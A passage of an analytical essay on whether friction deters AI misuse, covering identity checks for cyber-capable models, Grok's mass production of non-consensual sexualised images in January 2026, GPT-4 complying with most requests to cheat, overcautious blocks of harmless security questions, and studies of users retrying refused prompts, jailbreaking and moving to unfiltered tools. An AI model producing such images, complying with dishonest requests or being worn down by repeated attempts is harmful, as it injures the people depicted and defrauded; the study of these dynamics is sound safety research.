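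A service can check consent carefully without checking identity. Descript had the best consent check but one of the weakest identity checks, since it, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT required only a name, an email address or both. The other two services asked for more information, and they were the only ones that charged. Consumer Reports recommends that all of them collect card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. Few people would be put off by a $1 price, but having to give card details might deter a teenager who wants to make a teacher's voice say something disgusting, because the card may be in a parent's name.

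### Showing a passport to do security work

The most demanding friction in 2026 applies to access to models that are good at cybersecurity and biology. Providers often can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a defender or an intruder, so they try to find out who is asking.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block risky work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted security and life science users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In security, vetted customers go through a scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

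| Level | Who can apply | What they have to show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity and a description of their security work | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of professional attack testing, such as an accreditation | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test systems such as power grids | None |

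To join, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical identity document and a phone that can take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration number and attest to security controls, including background checks at the upper two levels. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level with the US government. It keeps members' data by default to look for misuse. Extortion and destructive attacks stay forbidden at every level.

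OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, though its application page for businesses now uses the name Daybreak. Individuals go through a government ID check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those who don't comply return to ordinary access. OpenAI is more selective for biology, where its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement. OpenAI also weighs their biosafety controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers, but nothing associated with weapons.

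These schemes block people who don't qualify and add friction for those who do. That friction should deter misuse unusually well, because an attacker who applies has to lie to a company that will hold their identity details and watch what they do next. A professional tester who misuses the access could lose their career as well as the account. OpenAI's vetted customers also agree to cover third-party claims arising from such misuse, with no cap on their liability.

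A determined attacker would probably rather steal or borrow a verified account than apply for one. The passkeys are a sensible precaution against this, as is Anthropic's rule that members replace their access keys at least every seven days. Both make stolen access harder to use, which is prevention rather than deterrence.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many drop out at the identity check, or how often verified users break the rules. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks meaningfully reduce the risk but are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and gives no figures. A low rate of misuse among verified users wouldn't by itself show that the checks deter misuse, because people with accreditations and employers were already unlikely to attack anyone.

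The companies could learn more by studying the applicants who give up. Each company has records of what many applicants asked its ordinary models before applying. If those who quit at the passport page had made more blocked requests than those with similar jobs and plans who finished, the check would seem to be deterring roughly the right people. If there were no difference, it might mostly be deterring people who dislike handing over their passports.

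### Who gives up first

Friction sorts people by how much they want something and what they stand to lose. Neither is the same as bad intent.

Friction should work best against a student who wants a sexual picture of a classmate on a dare. The impulse is brief, the picture has no lasting value, and the student has a reputation and a university place to lose, so a delay and an identity check would both help. A delay would do less against a student bent on revenge, but an identity check might still work. Brookman mentions a school athletic director in Maryland who reportedly cloned the principal's voice to fake a racist rant after the two had discussed the director's poor performance. Someone in that position has good reason to fear using a cloning service that records its customers' identities.

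Friction is poorly suited to deterring fraud. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised scam message from $4.60 to 12 cents. For 10,000 messages, that is a fall from $46,000 to $1,200, and a $20 subscription would add only a fifth of a cent per message. The possible gain is far larger. The head of a British energy company wired $240,000 after a call in what sounded like his boss's voice. Professional fraudsters can also sign up with someone else's documents, so an identity check may worry them much less than it worries a student.

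An influence operation needs hundreds of fake social media profiles but only one AI account to write for all of them, so it has to pass an identity check only once. Identification is a serious threat to people who want sexual images of children, but that gives them a strong reason to use a downloaded model, where no company can add friction. Most students who cheat already have an account, and a short delay will end before their deadline.

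Charging for a feature puts an obstacle in front of users but also earns the company money, as when X put Grok's image editing behind a paywall in early 2026.

Friction falls mostly on honest users because there are so many more of them. Suppose 10,000 security workers apply for access and 20 of them plan an attack (again, the numbers are invented). If the application takes half an hour, the applicants spend 5,000 hours on it in total. If it scares off 10 of the attackers, and 3% of the honest applicants give up or are wrongly rejected, about 30 defenders lose access to the tool for every attacker deterred. That might be justified when the danger is an attack on a power grid, but it would be absurd for prank voice clips. A two-second consent box would take the same 10,000 people less than six hours in total, so it is worth having even if it deters almost nobody.

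Access schemes sometimes wrongly reject applicants. A security researcher writes in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that Anthropic's scheme admitted them at once but OpenAI's rejected them, even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff told the researcher that they could not escalate the case. Safeguards can also block requests that don't look like an attack. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts how Claude blocked a question about patterns in the configuration options of a common programming tool.

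Some people can't get access however long they wait. Anthropic limits independent researchers to its lowest level, and OpenAI's scheme has no route for them in biology. A new testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's page also lists, as reasons for refusal, the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. A hospital's security team could therefore be refused access because of the country it is in, even if its attackers have a good enough model of their own and need no approval.

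Identity checks also create a privacy risk. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic has begun asking some ordinary Claude users for a government identity document, and an outside firm, Persona, checks it. Anthropic did not specify which uses trigger the request. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and linking a passport to the account makes those conversations much more sensitive if they leak. The loss of anonymity that makes a fraudster hesitate could also keep someone from asking about an abusive partner, and a count of reduced misuse would not capture that harm.

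## Grok's image editing in early 2026: a threat, a paywall and a block

Within eleven days in January 2026, the social network X tried a threat, then a paywall, then a block on Grok's image generator, which people were misusing on a huge scale. X didn't assign users to these measures at random, but much of the misuse was public, so outsiders could count the pictures. This makes the episode the nearest thing to a natural experiment on a live generator.

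The generator was Grok, the chatbot of xAI, which owns X. Grok has its own account on X, and users can mention it in a reply to anybody's post. If the student in the earlier example had found the classmate's photo there, a one-line reply could have been enough to make Grok post an altered version under the original, where she and her friends could see it. That one reply replaced four steps, which Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) list in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*: finding a tool, getting a photo, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere.

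### From launch to block in sixteen days

- 29 December 2025: X presented users with a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. It was free, with daily limits.
- 31 December: Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.
- 3 January 2026: X's safety team warned that it would punish people who prompted Grok for illegal content just as if they had uploaded it themselves. The penalties included permanent suspension, and X said it would work with the police where necessary.
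- 8 to 9 January: Grok's account stopped making pictures for people who didn't pay for X.
- 14 January: X announced that it had blocked the account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that this applied to paying users too.

### Five days with only a threat

X's threat comes close to the test suggested earlier, in which a company announces penalties before it changes anything else. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X announced no changes to Grok with the threat. X did not introduce the paywall until five days later.

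*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the pictures that Grok posted. The count rose from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post (about 35,000 a day) to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January (about 490,000 a day).

The second total covers days before and after the threat, but the peak allows a rough split. Conger and colleagues report that output rose to nearly 600,000 pictures a day. Even if Grok had made 600,000 on each of the four days up to 3 January, or 2.4 million in all, at least 2 million would remain for the next five days, or 400,000 a day. So output fell by no more than a third after the threat, and probably by much less. These figures cover all pictures, though, and the threat concerned only some of them.

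Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted the sexualised pictures that Grok posted in replies. From 31 December, she downloaded every picture from one hour of each day and used software to detect nudity or undress. According to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*, the count rose 16%, from 6,659 an hour on Monday 5 January to 7,751 on Wednesday 7 January. Counts from single hours vary a lot, so the rise may mean little, but they show no clear sign that the threat had a delayed effect. Oh's 24-hour count on 5 and 6 January also averaged about 6,700 an hour.

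The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Oh found 85% of Grok's pictures were sexualised. That implies about 7,900 pictures an hour in total, or 190,000 a day, less than half of 400,000. Oh may have missed many pictures, or the two counts may cover different things. Changes within one series are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

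People also kept asking for edits openly. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British research group, searched X by keyword for one hour on 7 January and found more than 1,600 requests to edit pictures of people, most of them sexual. Only six of the twenty most active accounts had joined in 2025, according to CIR's *Grok’d*, so most of these users had apparently not opened a new account for the purpose.

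### Why the threat was easy to ignore

X threatened people only over illegal content, and many of the pictures may have been legal where the user lived. Most of the sexualised pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. In Britain, according to CIR, it is a crime to share AI pictures that expose someone's breasts, buttocks or genitals, including through underwear or transparent clothing. It is less clear whether this covers pictures of someone in an ordinary bikini. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which implies that X thought they were legal elsewhere.

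X's own rules were broader than the threat. They prohibited sexual content depicting people without their consent, even where it was legal. A threat to close the accounts of people who broke that rule would have covered far more of the misuse.

Users could also see whether X was serious about its threat. Unlike in a private chat, where users can't see what happens to others who break the rules, anyone on X could scroll through the replies and see Grok fulfilling one request after another. This made a penalty seem unlikely and the requests seem normal. On 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", as CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports. A user who believed him could take any picture Grok produced as proof that it was legal.

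Little is publicly known about how often X carried out the threat. India reportedly made X remove 3,500 posts and 600 accounts, according to BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)*. That would be about 0.2% of the 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women that Conger and colleagues estimate Grok posted. A clearer legal threat might not have worked either. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), Cuevas and Ribeiro found that requests for such images on a 4chan board did not fall after the United States passed a law against publishing them.

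None of this rules out an effect on the most serious requests. X's statement named child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere, and people may have asked for less of it after 3 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok pictures from 29 December to 8 January, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. The group could compare the images in its sample from before and after 3 January, but with only 101 of them it would detect a large fall and could miss a modest one.

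### Musk's post and the appeal of a new toy

The threat also had to counteract whatever was driving the surge. Musk's post is an obvious candidate, because output rose sharply the same day. It advertised the feature to a very large audience and gave users an excuse, since the site's owner seemed to find such pictures funny. Unlike the women in most of the pictures, Musk had chosen to appear in a bikini. Anyone who had seen his post must have taken the company's threat less seriously when it came three days later.

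It is hard to separate the effect of the post from that of the feature's launch two days earlier. The launch alone doesn't seem to have been enough to bring output to its later level at first. Even if Grok had made all 311,762 of the earlier pictures on 29 and 30 December, that would be only about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the later average. But new features often take a few days to spread, and this one arrived during a holiday. Still more people will have learned what Grok could do from news coverage of the scandal.

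*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53% of a sample of 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. This figure doesn't establish that people were making these pictures before Musk's post, because it isn't broken down by day. Grok made most of that week's pictures on the last two days, so a sample drawn evenly from them would consist largely of pictures from after the post.

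Fading novelty explains the months that followed better than it explains January. If people had grown bored, output should have declined gradually, perhaps over weeks. Oh's count was still rising on 7 January, but by the morning of 9 January NBC News found that the number of sexualised pictures had dropped dramatically. Something X did between those dates must have caused most of that drop.

### What the paywall did

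According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, the European nonprofit behind *Grok Unleashed*, verified users made 22% of the pictures before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If the users who were already verified had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut output by 78%.

Output fell sharply, but X had apparently begun to filter requests at about the same time as it began to charge for them. On the morning of 9 January, NBC News noticed that Grok's account had largely stopped making sexualised pictures of identifiable people. CP24 reports that in the following days, researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that Grok was ignoring some requests from paying users and toning down others. Both observations came before X announced the block.

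AI Forensics found that the share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13 or 14 January. Charging users could explain this only if those who paid had already been making far fewer such pictures than those who didn't. Given the overall share of 53%, about 65% of free users' pictures would have had to show minimal attire, compared with under 10% of verified users' pictures. This is possible but hard to believe. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of such pictures, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. The filter therefore more likely changed what the pictures showed, while both measures probably reduced their number.

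Picture-making was still much less common weeks later. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the messages mentioning Grok in late December were requests for pictures. When Fontana and colleagues sampled 2 million conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, only 2.5% contained a picture Grok had made. Only the first figure includes requests that Grok didn't fulfil, so requests fell by less than these numbers suggest. Some of the fall may also be due to the novelty wearing off.

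The fee was a much bigger obstacle for some people than for others. St. Clair had paid $8 a month, and someone who wanted one picture as a joke would pay that full amount for it. Fontana and colleagues found 309 forbidden pictures from just nine accounts, an average of 34 each, or about 24 cents a picture for a month's subscription. The real cost was lower, because their sample missed many conversations. Anyone who already subscribed paid nothing extra.

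CIR also thinks the paywall has a similar benefit to an identity check, because paying users are easier to trace and banned users can't return as easily if they need new billing details. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, doubted this and told Nolan that people could give false information and use temporary payment methods. CIR concedes that X accepted cryptocurrency but thinks that even paying that way would put off casual users.

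The users who left were probably casual ones, although nobody has measured this. The possibility of being traced did not deter the 839 people who requested the forbidden pictures that Fontana and colleagues found. They asked in public, at a time when Grok's account officially served only subscribers, so most of them had presumably given X some payment details.

### After the bikini block

After X's block of 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still dressed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

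The later data fit this pattern. Fontana and colleagues sorted the successful requests into overlapping types. Of these requests, 60% were for more revealing clothing, 54% for a sexualised outfit such as a bunny suit, and 42% for the removal of clothes or more exposed skin. Only 5% were for swimwear, whereas "bikini" had been one of the most prominent words in requests for pictures in late December.

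Users may have learned which requests still worked and changed their wording. Or they may have kept asking for bikinis and been refused, which the study would not show because Fontana and colleagues looked only at conversations in which Grok produced a picture. Either way, the filter stopped one kind of picture much better than it stopped the general practice. Three quarters of the successful conversations combined two or more types of request. Many individual edits would look harmless without the photo, so a filter that looks for particular words will miss them.

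X blocked some pictures only in countries where they were illegal, which could have provided a better test. If X released the number of requests by country, including those Grok refused, researchers could compare countries with and without the block, before and after it took effect. A fall in requests only where the block applied would suggest that refusals discourage people from asking. Counts of finished pictures can't show this, because they fall whenever a filter works, even if everyone keeps asking.

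### Why 3% can't be compared with 65%

Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made a picture ended in non-consensual sexual imagery. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had put the sexualised share at 65% in early January. It is tempting to conclude that X's measures reduced misuse by 95%, but the two figures measure different things. Even the estimates for the weeks around New Year differ by a factor of two:

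| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | A person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | A person in revealing clothing, a sexual position or suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January | Suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
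| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | An explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The Center's definition did not require that an image be made without consent. A swimsuit picture that a woman asked Grok to make from her own photo would have counted, and so might a picture of an invented character in underwear. Fontana and colleagues used much stricter criteria. An AI model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations in which a user seemed to ask for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human then checked all of the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full set. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

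The later study also counted whole conversations rather than single pictures. It missed 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, in some cases perhaps because X had removed them. By then, Grok's account officially made pictures only for subscribers. Fontana and colleagues say they have no comparable figures from before the restrictions and can't tell whether this kind of misuse rose or fell.

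Even a perfect comparison of these shares would be weak evidence about deterrence, because the shares leave out requests that Grok refuses. Suppose Grok makes 9,700 ordinary pictures. If users also send 300 forbidden requests and Grok fulfils them all, 3% of its pictures are forbidden. If they send 6,000 and Grok refuses 95% of them, it still makes 300 forbidden pictures and the share is again 3%, even though twenty times as many people may be trying.

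The study is more useful as evidence that the problem continued. Forbidden pictures appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they appeared in just over 6% of the conversations with pictures. Of the 839 users responsible, 170 made more than one successful request and accounted for 56% of the cases. X could have prevented more than half of the successful requests by stopping these 170 users, although some might have come back under new names.

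### The same pictures in a separate app

These counts cover only what Grok's account posted in public. On 9 January, when the paywall appeared, NBC News tested the other ways of using Grok on photos of a person who had consented. The separate app still put the person in a revealing swimsuit, and neither the app nor the Grok tab inside X required payment. CIR found that users could access the website without logging in. The block of 14 January didn't extend to the app or the website either.

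The paywall therefore charged for something people could get free a few taps away. Some of the drop in public pictures must be displacement, but nobody outside the company knows how much. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This doesn't show that people had moved there from X, because AI Forensics and the magazine Wired had already reported on 7 January, before the paywall, that people were making explicit pornography on Grok's website.

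xAI could settle the question by checking how many people who lost free editing on X started using the app or the website that week. Journalists could only test whether the pictures were still available, and they were. In February, Grok still made sexualised images for reporters who told it that the people shown had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised AI images of real women that users had posted on X over the previous month.

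Even if everyone had moved to the app, the harm would have changed. Grok's account posted the picture under the woman's own photo within seconds, while an app user makes it in private and has to save and post it, which restores some of the steps the account had removed. That might stop a student who wanted to amuse friends in a thread, but it would make no difference to one who only wanted to have the picture.

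## Refused requests: who stops, who tries again and who goes elsewhere

X's block in January changed what Grok would draw but, like any refusal, it didn't necessarily change what people wanted or how often they asked for it.

After a refusal, a user can give up, try again or use another tool. People who give up may fear a ban, feel ashamed or conclude that the tool won't do what they want. Only their later behaviour can show whether the refusal deterred them from misuse or just from using that tool.

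### Asking a machine to cheat

A set of experiments on cheating separates what people ask for from what a machine agrees to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. People saw the ten rolls in private, so they could lie for a little extra money. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it for them in one of three ways:

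| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---:|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did gave almost the same results.

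No group faced a penalty, so fear can't explain the differences. The groups differed in how plainly people had to ask for a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can think "I never told it to cheat", an excuse of the kind Sykes and Matza described. People may also have taken the dial as permission, since the researchers had put "maximize profit" on it. Either way, a product's design can change how many people ask for something dishonest before any safeguard is involved.

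An ordinary chat box seems to be one of the less tempting designs. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter of the instructions, by their own account, asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human helper. A "make it sexier" button in an image editor would be closer to the dial.

The machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, though. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that human helpers carried out 42% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, although they earned a bonus for following instructions, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second game, where people could under-report their income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% for human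 helpers and 61% for GPT-4.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to restrain four models, all old by late 2026. They tested a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting it. They placed each message either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. The prohibition at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the messages, but the three newer models were harder to restrain.

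The researchers added the messages to requests that people had already written, so the prohibitions could affect only the models. These results therefore aren't evidence that prohibitions deter people. To test deterrence, the researchers would have to show people the same sentence before they wrote their instructions and count how many still asked for cheating.

### Leaving the chat or trying again

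Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading, because people who make risky requests behave differently from the start. To partly avoid this problem, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for cases where the same model refused one request and answered a nearly identical one, which can happen because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Kireyev searched two large collections of real chats with 15 models for these cases, then checked whether the user sent another message.

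The data allowed 13 precise estimates, each for one model and one group of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for what people had asked changed some estimates a lot. For one model, the estimated drop was 21 points before the adjustment and 3 after it.

The estimates measure only whether people sent another message after the first reply. That matters to a company that wants to keep its customers, but it is a poor guide to misuse. A person who closed the window may have opened another tool, which the logs wouldn't record, while anyone who accepted the refusal and asked about something unrelated counts as having continued.

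In a group of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations chosen for their risky prompts, nearly half of the messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Another 41% were blank, so the share among messages with any text was 78%. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who saw a refusal as just an obstacle. The chats came from research-related platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the share is probably lower among ordinary customers.

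*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports less extreme results for people who used AI to write stories. When the AI refused a sensitive prompt, the user's next prompt was the same text 17% of the time. But people also repeated their prompt 8% of the time after getting an answer, perhaps to see another version of the story, so refusals explain only about half of the repeats that followed them. For the average user, repeating a refused prompt worked about 36% of the time. These figures suggest that about 6% of the prompts sent after a refusal were exact repeats that worked, not counting reworded requests.

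The same logs contain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In chains of related prompts that included a jailbreak, the first jailbreak was the opening prompt 83% of the time. So most of these users had decided to try one before they received any refusal in that chain, possibly because of refusals in earlier chats. A better-worded refusal would reach them only after that decision.

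People who retry a refused request may not be misusing the tool. In one Reddit post that Gao and colleagues studied, a user complained about having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered a filter. One image tool's help page told users whose pictures came out blurred that they could "always try again with a different prompt". All 14 tools in the study prohibited users from getting around their restrictions, so following that advice might technically have broken the rules. A provider that treats every second attempt as a sign of bad intent will therefore wrongly suspect many novelists and illustrators.

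Another user in the study complained that "each bad strike counts towards a hidden 'ban' counter". This person saw a refusal as a step towards a penalty. For deterrence, that belief matters more than whether the counter exists. The possibility of a ban probably worries people with harmless requests most, because they want to keep using the tool and can't tell what will count against them.

Gao and colleagues also found Reddit posts reporting that each of the six tools discussed had blocked obvious misuse, such as requests for pornography, scams or hate speech. These posts are weak evidence that such requests usually fail, because people who get a chatbot to write a scam have good reason not to post about it.

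### How to say no

How a model refuses a request affects how people feel about the response. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a request and rate the response. Some responses refused flatly, while others explained why or suggested a safer topic. A fourth kind gave general information without the specific details the person wanted and never mentioned refusing. People still preferred a full answer, but this partial answer lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Whether the imagined reason was harmless or malicious made almost no difference.

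Partial answers look attractive to a company worried about losing customers, but they are less attractive as a deterrent because users don't learn from them that a rule exists. The same is true when a forbidden request produces an ordinary picture. But a vague answer also gives a determined user less information about what triggered the safeguard, and a less annoyed user may be less likely to look for a laxer tool. Zheng and colleagues measured opinions, not later requests, so their results can't show which of these effects is larger.

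Explanations may also lose their value when refusals are frequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 people a series of 18 responses and found that explanations made refusals more satisfying only when refusals were rare. The AI in that study refused because it lacked reliable information, not because a request was forbidden. If the result carries over to forbidden requests, a provider that refuses many harmless requests will have trouble getting users to listen when it explains a serious rule.

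### People who try a hundred times

Companies and researchers who deliberately attack AI systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming) often succeed if they keep trying. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. About 42% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. Every request produced at least one answer without the usual refusal wording, but some of those answers were gibberish, so counting refusals alone would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

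If all requests were equally likely to succeed and attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt would produce a 42% success rate over 100 attempts. In reality, some requests are much easier than others. Still, a filter that stops 99.5% of attempts may stop far fewer than 99.5% of the people who keep trying.

On the same assumption, a casual user who stops after two attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. Testers also have time, skill and no fear of punishment, so red-team results show what a determined user may achieve and can't be used to estimate how many users get forbidden output. If each refused attempt on a hosted service carried a 1-in-20 chance of a ban, a user would have about a 60% chance of still having the account after 10 refusals, but less than a 1% chance after 100. Refusals can delay a user long enough to be banned, provided that the company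 notices the attempts and the user can't easily open a new account.

### When a large deepfake site closed

A user who can't get a forbidden picture from one tool may get it from another, or ask someone else to make it. The best evidence on this displacement concerns websites where people share and request sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. About a week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest of these sites, shut down after losing a service provider.

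In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum, and the researchers withheld the names of the other two. Their method depends on each site having sections for other kinds of pornography as well as deepfakes, because the law and the closure should not have affected those other sections much.

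The researchers used those sections to estimate how busy the deepfake sections would have been without the closure, a technique called synthetic control. They looked for a weighted mix of the other sections whose activity closely matched the deepfake section's before April, then assumed that the match would have continued. Suppose that 60% of the posts in one section plus 40% of those in another had matched the deepfake section's total for months. If that mix came to 1,000 posts a week after the closure and the deepfake section had 1,700, the estimated effect would be 700 extra posts a week.

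To check whether chance could explain such a gap, Cuevas and Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it. They treated a change in a deepfake section as clear if it stood out more than any change in those other sections.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference | Clear change? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | Yes |
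| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | Yes |
| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | No |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | No |

Most measures of activity on these sites rose, and activity did not fall overall. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% requested sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

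I doubt that people moving from MrDeepfakes caused most of the rise. Cuevas and Ribeiro cite counts of 48,734 posts on that site over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier towards the end, but something else probably contributed too. Better image generators are an obvious candidate, because they would increase posts in the AI sections but not in the comparison sections. The estimated effect of the law and the closure would then include the effect of better generators.

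The study also can't separate the effects of the law and the closure, which came a week apart. Activity on Site A began to outpace the comparison in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan had just been offline for eleven days, and it had so few comparison sections that even the largest change would rank first by chance one time in ten. The law may have deterred some people, and the deepfake sections might have grown even faster without it.

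The law's failure to reduce activity would not be surprising, though, because deterrence research would predict little effect from a penalty that nobody has seen applied. Cuevas and Ribeiro found no evidence that the sites were taking images down. In October 2025, a 4chan user asked whether the police had arrested anyone under the new law, and another replied that they hadn't and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day.

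### Learning to do without a provider

That exchange comes from *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people get the means to make sexual deepfakes. It covers 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. On 4chan, 75% of requests for tools or guidance were about ways to generate images independently, for example with downloadable models.

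A stricter filter on ChatGPT does not affect someone who runs a model privately. If the downloaded model refuses a request, another user may already have shared an altered version that will answer it.

Learning to make deepfakes takes effort, but some people manage it. Among the 172 named 4chan users who posted generated images, 71 had started out in other roles, usually by joining the general conversation. Before posting their first image, 40 of those 71 had been in contact with someone who taught others. Named users wrote fewer than 5% of the comments and were probably keener than most, so these figures don't show how many casual visitors learn to make deepfakes. But they suggest that the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, and that other users are willing to teach.

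Medeiros and colleagues also suggest that enforcement elsewhere pushed people towards the forum. In May, a major site for sharing models removed those made to imitate real people, and mentions of tools and guides rose briefly in July and August. But the researchers' data begin in June, so they have no count from before the removal, and the rise could just as easily be an ordinary fluctuation.

Most people don't need to learn any of this, because commercial apps will make sexual images of real people for them. The researchers identified 54 such apps in Reddit posts. More than a quarter of the users who promoted the apps linked to more than one, and some linked to as many as 11. A student whom ChatGPT refuses may need only a quick search to find one of these apps, many of which reward customers for recruiting others.

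Switching tools is even easier for someone who wants text. Any general chatbot can write a polite letter about an overdue invoice or an essay on the French Revolution. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health support, one person described moving from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals. That person had a legitimate need, but a fraudster could do the same. An influence operation could also split its work between several models from the start, so that no provider sees enough to recognise the campaign and a ban from one interrupts only part of it.

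### Why many people still go without

Refusals may still prevent some misuse, because displacement is rarely complete. Clarke's review of street crime found no study in which all the crime had moved. For online bans, Cuevas and Ribeiro cite some studies in which banning a community reduced its activity and others in which members carried on elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, for example, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

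Even on 4chan, people who asked others to generate an image rarely got one in a public reply. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 such requests, of which only 62, or about 0.4%, received an image. Their software missed some replies, and people may have sent images privately, so the true share was higher. It would still have to be many times higher before a forum could replace a tool that produces a picture within seconds. In the cheating experiments, human helpers carried out fewer than half of the fully dishonest requests, which also suggests that it is harder to find a person who will comply than a machine that will.

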